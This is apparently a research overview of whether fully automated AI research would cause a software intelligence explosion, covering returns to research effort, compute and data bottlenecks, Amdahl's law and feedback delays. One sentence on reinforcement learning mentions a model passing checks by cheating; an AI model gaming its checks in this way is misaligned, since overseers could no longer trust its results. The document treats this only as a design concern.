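The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its effect easier to see:

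growth rate of A = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed number of researchers, E stays the same and the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. To keep growth steady, a field has to keep adding researchers. Economists have found this in areas as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

Full automation changes this because better software then supplies the extra researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour becomes proportional to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives:

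growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r equals 1, it stays constant.

More intuitively, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done in a field doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as good. In Forethought's example, r is about 0.6 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion.

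The assumption that labour is proportional to software quality is safest for inference efficiency, which directly determines how many copies of the AI can run. When gains in training efficiency are used to build a more capable model instead of running more copies, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a given gain is equivalent to the same proportional increase in researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

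Values of r from different papers are not always comparable. Some economists measure research effort by spending on both equipment and people, which gives higher values of r than counting labour alone. Ord uses r for a different quantity.

### A worked example

To see how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. This makes r about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because recent estimates suggest that software improvements currently double training efficiency in about that time.

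The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The table shows how the acceleration builds up.

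| Doublings completed | Months since the start | Length of the latest doubling, in months | Software quality compared with the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 16.0 | 0.9 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 17.2 | 0.5 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

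The pace of progress only about doubles over the first ten months, which people could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. Most of the acceleration comes in the next seven months.

If the doublings continued in the same way, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months, so the equation stops making sense only a couple of months after the point Chan and colleagues calculate. They acknowledge that it breaks down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

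The example starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump that might come when millions of AI researchers first join the work. Forethought roughly guesses that this jump could shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Every doubling time in the model scales in proportion to the first, so if the first doubling took one month, all nine would take just under four months.

Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the second takes 41 days and the fifth takes 100. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this may be roughly similar to the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from software and hardware together. With an r of 3 and the same first doubling,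 the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five.

r cannot stay above 1 forever, because any fixed amount of hardware has a limit to what it can do. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability. Humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Developers are also likely to train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These points make an early limit less likely, but they do not show how quickly r would fall as AI approached a more distant one.

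### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for full automation, because the equation treats human and AI labour alike. They divide the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. In Forethought's rough example for computer algorithms in general, the typical family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of people in computer programming grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions behind the figure are questionable.

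Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made more careful estimates of r for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and existing estimates of efficiency gains as a proxy for software progress. Their statistical method produces a range of plausible values as well as a central estimate.

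All three central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which points towards acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, gives 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. But the 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, are wide. They run from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values at which progress would slow down.

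Computer chess, which has some of the best data, gives a lower estimate of 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs have ratings that track their strength over time, whereas the three AI fields have only an average rate of improvement. Chess programs have much less in common with future AI researchers than language models do, so this is weak evidence against an explosion. It does show that better data will not necessarily raise the estimates.

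Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, its staff grew about 2.3 times a year and its spending on compute about 3.7 times a year. They treated both as research inputs and gave compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. Software efficiency improved about threefold a year over the same period. These figures give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. This r is the return to adding staff and compute together, while a software intelligence explosion would add only labour.

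### Weaknesses in the estimates

Papers are a poor measure of research effort because many people at AI companies train models without publishing, and useful ideas cross from one field to another. For example, language models use a type of connection between layers that was heavily inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Chan and colleagues point out that such omissions distort r only if effort in the missing fields has grown at a different rate from effort in the included fields. Ho and Whitfill suspect that it has, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. Including more academic research would therefore lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

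Measures of software progress are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Including their margins of error, the estimates range from 1.1 to 300. Some estimates of r use a factor of three, while the newsletter gives ten as more likely. If nothing else changed, using ten instead of three would roughly double r.

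The rapid growth of compute throughout the period is a more serious problem, because some inventions help more when developers use more compute. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with an older type called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

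Someone who measured progress over a period when training runs grew thirtyfold would therefore see software efficiency improve about fourfold, even if nobody had invented anything. In the growth model, this improvement would count as the result of research, which would make r look higher than it is. The effect may be very large. The same line of research found that only about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of the scale of training. The results are extrapolated from small experiments to runs about a hundred thousand times larger, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, they are a strong reason to doubt that past values of r would hold if compute stopped growing.

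The estimated λ also looks wrong. An average of 1.40 would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Theory suggests λ should be no higher than 1, because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

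If they are right about the ratio, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. Keeping r at 1.39 and reducing λ to 1 lowers β to about 0.72, and each doubling then takes about 82% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress would become ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of the example's 17. An error in λ alone therefore matters much less than an error in r.

Other gaps in the data suggest that r could be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the programs that let models use tools. They also measure efficiency, so they may miss that a more capable researcher could achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Forethought guesses that each of these omissions could as much as double r, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of hardware. That range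 runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, so it leaves the question of an explosion almost completely open.

The equation may not apply to such large changes. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, not for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two. Ho and Whitfill note that it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, the equation would allow unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

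### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

The growth model also treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

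Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Doing the same task better therefore counts as an efficiency improvement, although most researchers would call it a capability improvement. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on one cannot fully make up for too little work on another.

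Acceleration can sustain itself only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone let AI do its own tasks with fewer and fewer resources, but the tasks left to people still hold up the research. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across all of them. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r. Both values must be above 1, and the lower one sets the pace in the long run.

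Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the work models do per unit of compute, grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies grow by a factor of about 2.4. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of staff, which puts the returns on efficiency only just above the threshold.

No list of all AI research tasks exists from which to measure capability directly, so Tadepalli uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that the longest time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the growth that came from extra compute, the returns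 on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, but the returns would have to be less than a third as high to fall below the threshold.

To allow for errors in the data, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible values:

- in 49%, both returns were above 1 and an explosion followed
- in 37%, only efficiency was too slow
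- in 7%, only capability was too slow
- in 7%, both were too slow.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, across ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different share, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the more likely bottleneck, and Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49%.

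Rapid growth in what AI can do is therefore not enough to show that an explosion is close. Chan and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, faster than the rate Tadepalli used. A faster rate would raise the returns on capability, which are already high, but would not change the returns on efficiency.

The rate of efficiency gains is also the least certain number in the calculation. Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the prices of openly available models. Used alone, that estimate would put the returns on efficiency at about 1.4. The lowest of the four, which counts only improvements that do not depend on the scale of training, would put them at about 0.1. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Measuring this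 rate more accurately would do more to settle the question than improving the measurements of all the other inputs combined.

Precise results from such uncertain inputs can easily mislead. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) tries to forecast the speed and size of an explosion. Tadepalli lists its range for r as 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that people would take the formal presentation of the estimates as evidence for the forecast. The criticism is fair for any single figure from these models, including the 17 months in the worked example. The models are more useful for showing which measurements would change the answer.

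Tadepalli's model assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe what would happen if AI did all the research. It also treats AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect this ability to drive an intelligence explosion. And it counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

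## Whether computing power and data would hold it back

An AI system can propose a change to a training method in minutes, but testing the change usually requires training a model with it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that research needs both compute to find out which ideas work and researchers to come up with experiments worth running. The growth model has a term for researchers but none for the chips used to test their ideas.

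### Why a million researchers might queue

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments at a time and each experiment takes a day. If 1,000 researchers share the chips, each gets a turn every ten days. If a million share them, each gets a turn every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the company still completes only 100 experiments a day.

The extra researchers would still help somewhat, because they could spend far more thought on choosing and designing each experiment. If one experiment in 50 now leads to an improvement and better choices raised that to one in five, the same chips would produce ten times as many improvements. But even perfect choices could produce only 50 times as many. After that, the researchers would have to find larger improvements or ways to test them using less computing power.

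AI researchers also need chips to run. The company could shorten the queue by running fewer of them or by taking chips from its customers, though the second option would reduce its revenue and would work only once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats experimental, inference and training compute as separate places where the feedback loop could stall.

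### The elasticity of substitution

The queue matters less if thinking can easily replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A printer who can buy the same paper from two mills will switch to whichever is cheaper, so σ is very high. A glove maker needs one left glove for every right one, whatever they cost, so σ is zero.

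Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into the growth model. They replace its research labour with a research effort F, which combines research compute K and labour L:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows while compute stays fixed and both have equal weight.

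| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | about 250,000 times | none |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

If σ is above 1, compute does not change the condition for an explosion, which is that r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed team of human researchers set off an explosion by itself.

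When σ equals 1, the result depends heavily on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill give it a weight of two-thirds, which would divide their central estimates of r by three, to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would slow down. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which compute has a weight of only 0.45. With that weight, the estimate of r for language models would be about 1.04, just above the threshold.

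Even with a σ below 1, progress could be fast for a while. At 0.9, research effort could grow several hundredfold before levelling off, while at 0.5 it could only double.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay.

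σ is estimated at 2.58 when measured in raw compute. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that pay shrank as a share of their costs. We would expect this if compute can easily replace people, and presumably vice versa.

The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow along with the company's largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's other version counts how many experiments near that size a company could run. If its largest run becomes ten times as big, it needs ten times the research compute for the same number of experiments. Measured this way, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of staff, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers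 doesn't help without more experiments, and adding experiments doesn't help without more researchers.

Neither estimate is solid. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption particularly weakens the estimate that is near zero. If the ratio is fixed, so is the number of large experiments a company can run, and the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

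The 2.58 estimate is also less robust than it looks. It falls to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

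Chan and colleagues take this evidence to mean that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments do need this.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

The history of language models suggests that some ideas need large tests. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They changed the components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

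Most components each made training less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. The historical estimate was still almost 300 times larger than this total for small models.

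Much of the gap comes from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate that switching to the Transformer brought a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more training data added another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

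If future improvements are similar, a company that stopped adding compute would also lose much of its software progress. It might fail to recognise an idea as important as the Transformer, because such an idea can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text, every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

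The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the results for large budgets are extrapolations. Researchers have also spent much less effort on tuning LSTMs at different sizes than on tuning Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

### How far small experiments can go

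Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that improvements of this kind make an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small. The argument depends on a guess that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or only about 42% in three months, so little of the gain measured over that time can come from larger training runs.

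If the guess is right, companies' internal figures reflect invention more fairly than the public record does. But the published estimates of r come largely from long-run trends, during which compute grew enormously. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a case where progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which Forethought says could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

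A more direct reply is that researchers do not have to test everything at full size. They can train a series of small models, see how performance changes with size and extend the trend to larger models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that AI might find better ways to do it.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can trust experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. This gain is large but happens only once. If the trustworthy fraction stays at a thousandth, small experiments still have to grow in step with the largest runs, so the conditions for an explosion do not change. The bottleneck loosens only if extrapolation from small experiments keeps improving.

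Extrapolation can also go wrong without anyone noticing for years. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, and later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. The old rule did well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but fell further behind the corrected one as training runs grew. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, this correction accounts for the 3.7-fold gain.

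Experiments could also come to need less compute. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This would help a great deal if researchers could keep learning from models of today's level, but not if they always needed models close to the new best ones, because the company would use the same savings to improve its best models.

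### What recent models needed

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published evidence that recent progress needed less training compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations (single calculations) to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable anywhere, and many needed considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations.

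This counts against the view that software improves only when training runs grow quickly. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also concluded that progress may speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

But 10^26 operations is an upper bound for a single year, so it doesn't show a trend. It is also more than 7,000 times the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, which leaves plenty of room for improvements that depend on scale. The figure covers only the compute used to make the finished models and leaves out the research into how to make them. Kaplan himself writes that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute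 when they become more productive, and that once this extra compute is counted, AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

Compute may not stay fixed for long either. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This could relieve the shortage, but only as fast as suppliers can make the chips and power stations can supply their electricity.

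### The limits of human text

Training also uses data, and people produce a limited amount of it. Chan and colleagues report that by 2028 the supply of internet text will be growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Companies pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

Better data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models using different combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on a far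 larger part of the web, and its makers trained a separate model to pick out the most useful pages.

Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same large collection of web pages, and selecting from a fixed collection can't continue forever. Patel and Han expect the main source of progress in this first stage of training to stall if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute, though they see no particular reason to think it will be. Small models benefit more from careful selection than large ones, which have room to learn from almost everything. The newer designs also made very large training runs possible, which the experiment could not measure.

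Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Part of software progress is learning more from the same data, and researchers can use one dataset for many experiments, so they may not need an ever-growing amount. Improving the data's quality is harder. Companies can now do this by drawing on experts' knowledge or by having AI rebuild software that people have already written, but once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist.

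New techniques cause a similar problem. Language models are good at working with the Transformer because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, human writing will contain nothing about it, so the AI's successors could be worse at working with it than with the Transformer. The AI could write the missing tutorials itself, but that would take time and compute.

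Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps apply at every stage. In the earlier worked example, the first three doublings of software quality took 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 6.8, 5.1 and 3.9 months, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

The argument is sound if the handicap stays about the same size, but it fails if good data becomes steadily harder to make. In the same example, the doublings would stop getting shorter if the handicap grew by about a third with each doubling. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but nobody has measured it for systems above human level.

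### Learning from checkable attempts

The main alternative to human data is post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems that a program can check. This method can let a model surpass its teachers, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

The developer still needs suitable problems, each with a setting where the model can work and a reliable way to check its work. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* judged in May 2025 that the number of useful settings was then the limit on reinforcement learning, though companies were rapidly adding more. Automated researchers could build more of these settings, as long as the checks test the intended skill and the model can't pass by cheating.

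AI research suits this method well, because an agent can test its own changes to a training program. But each test uses chips that other experiments also need, so solving the data problem this way could make the compute problem worse.

Chan and colleagues expect feedback to be slower, noisier or more expensive in biology and other fields that depend on the physical world. Researchers can automatically check within seconds whether a piece of code runs, but they have no comparable check for whether a new drug will help patients over the next year. AI could therefore improve very quickly at AI research and much more slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones.

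Forethought expects the lag to be short. The learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a neural network trained on chess plays Go badly. Similarly, if AI researchers discovered a method that learns from as few examples as people do, it would probably work for many other jobs. For any one job, a thousand people wearing cameras could record about 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, although companies may refuse to share their data. Such recordings would teach AI only what people already know how to do, and not, for example, the effects of an untested drug.

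### Experiments that could settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data can't resolve these questions and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose three:

- **Data against algorithms.** Researchers would train models with different combinations of algorithms and data to see how much each contributes. Patel and Han have since done this with small models.
- **Random compute budgets.** A company would give some researchers more compute than others, at random, and compare how many improvements each group finds.
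- **Small runs against large ones.** Researchers would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The random budgets would give the most direct evidence about σ. If researchers with a tenth of the usual compute found almost as many improvements, careful thought would seem to be a good substitute for experiments, but not if they found only a tenth as many. The company would also have to test the improvements in large runs, because those found with little compute might work only at small scale. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own.

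A trial with human researchers might vary the compute per person by a factor of ten. But millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips would each have thousands of times less compute than researchers have now, and σ may be different at that level. Testing algorithms at the largest scale also requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

Companies could supply some of the missing information through disclosure, without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic has started publishing figures on how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Similar figures from several companies over several years would let economists replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research always uses a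 third as much compute as training.

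## Whether slow steps and unautomated tasks would hold it back

Even with plenty of chips and data, a company's research could be limited by its slowest parts. People may still have to do some tasks because AI does them badly, and some steps, such as a long training run, take months however clever the researchers are. These parts take up a larger share of the total time as AI speeds up everything else.

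### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it. The same formula works for research. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast and the rest stays as it was, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of the work by a factor of 100. That work now takes 0.9 days, but the other ten days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times as fast. If AI speeds up 99 days of the work instead, the project takes just under two days, which is about 50 times as fast.

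| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that work goes 10 times as fast | If it goes 100 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |

The last column is the ceiling, 1 ÷ (1 − f). When AI can help with only half the work, even a vastly better AI makes little difference. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science in general and calculates that making 40% of the work 90 times as fast would speed up the whole by only about 65%. He calls this analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks don't change.

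Anthropic sees Amdahl's law in its own work, where human code review has become a new bottleneck. Outside engineering, employees who work with the models now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Anthropic argues that progress would still compound even if its models never learned to choose research directions well, because choosing them is only a single-digit percentage of the work. Amdahl's law supports a weaker conclusion. If people keep 9% of the work, research can become at most 11 times as fast, and if they keep 1%, at most 100 times. Either speedup would be enormous, but it would level off as it approached its limit. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep taking over more of the remaining work.

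People may also keep some tasks that AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could leave people in research jobs even after AI can do the same work at the same cost. A rule requiring a person to approve every training run would be designed to have this effect. Such checks are a safeguard, but they also slow research, so a company in a race has a reason to drop them.

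### When the human share keeps shrinking

In Amdahl's law, the automated share of the work is fixed. If AI raises that share from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the maximum overall speedup rises from 10 times to 100 and then to 1,000. Tasks that only people can do therefore need not stop an acceleration, as long as their share keeps falling fast enough.

Tadepalli's model of AI research includes this. It also drops the assumption that every task is equally indispensable. If AI labour were unlimited, the most research effort a company could achieve would be:

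ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. If σ is zero, nothing can make up for a neglected task, and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370 times the original effort when AI can do 90% of the tasks, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law. When AI can do 99%, the ceiling is about 134,000 times the original effort.

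These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so they are not forecasts, but they show how much depends on σ. A company whose people are slow to choose between experiments might have AI prepare and analyse more of them, and the human task would then matter less than its share of the work suggests. If every result has to wait for a person's approval, Amdahl's law is closer to the truth.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones identifies similar unknowns for research in general. He writes that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which AI research tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

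### Automating several fields together

Progress in one field can also make up for slow progress in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which advances in one make researchers in the others more productive. Better software, for instance, could help design better chips, which could run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

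A simplified version shows why this makes an explosion easier. Suppose that software and chip research each have returns to research effort (r) of 0.6. If AI automates only one of them, progress slows down because r is below 1. If it automates both, and gains in either field increase the AI labour available to both, the returns add up to 1.2 and progress speeds up.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but there is little evidence on whether this will happen in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite the work only as showing what could happen in principle.

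Mathematicians say a quantity has a singularity if it grows to infinity by a definite date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. The equations produce it partly because they treat progress as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping with the next. In practice, a company has to build the chip or train the model before it can help with further improvements.

### Why the length of each turn matters

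In August 2026 Ord showed how much changes when a model includes these delays. He compares an intelligence explosion to the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter much, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

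The argument needs very little mathematics:

1. Suppose that each turn of the loop takes a year. Only a limited number of turns can then finish before any given date.
2. Each turn adds a finite amount of ability. A limited number of finite gains has a finite total, however large the gains are.
3. Ability can therefore become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many turns finish before it.
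4. For that to happen, the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough for all the turns together to fit into a finite period.

For example, if ability starts at 1 and grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to its square, it becomes infinite after one year. If it instead increases once a year by its square, it reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million after the fifth. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability always remains finite.

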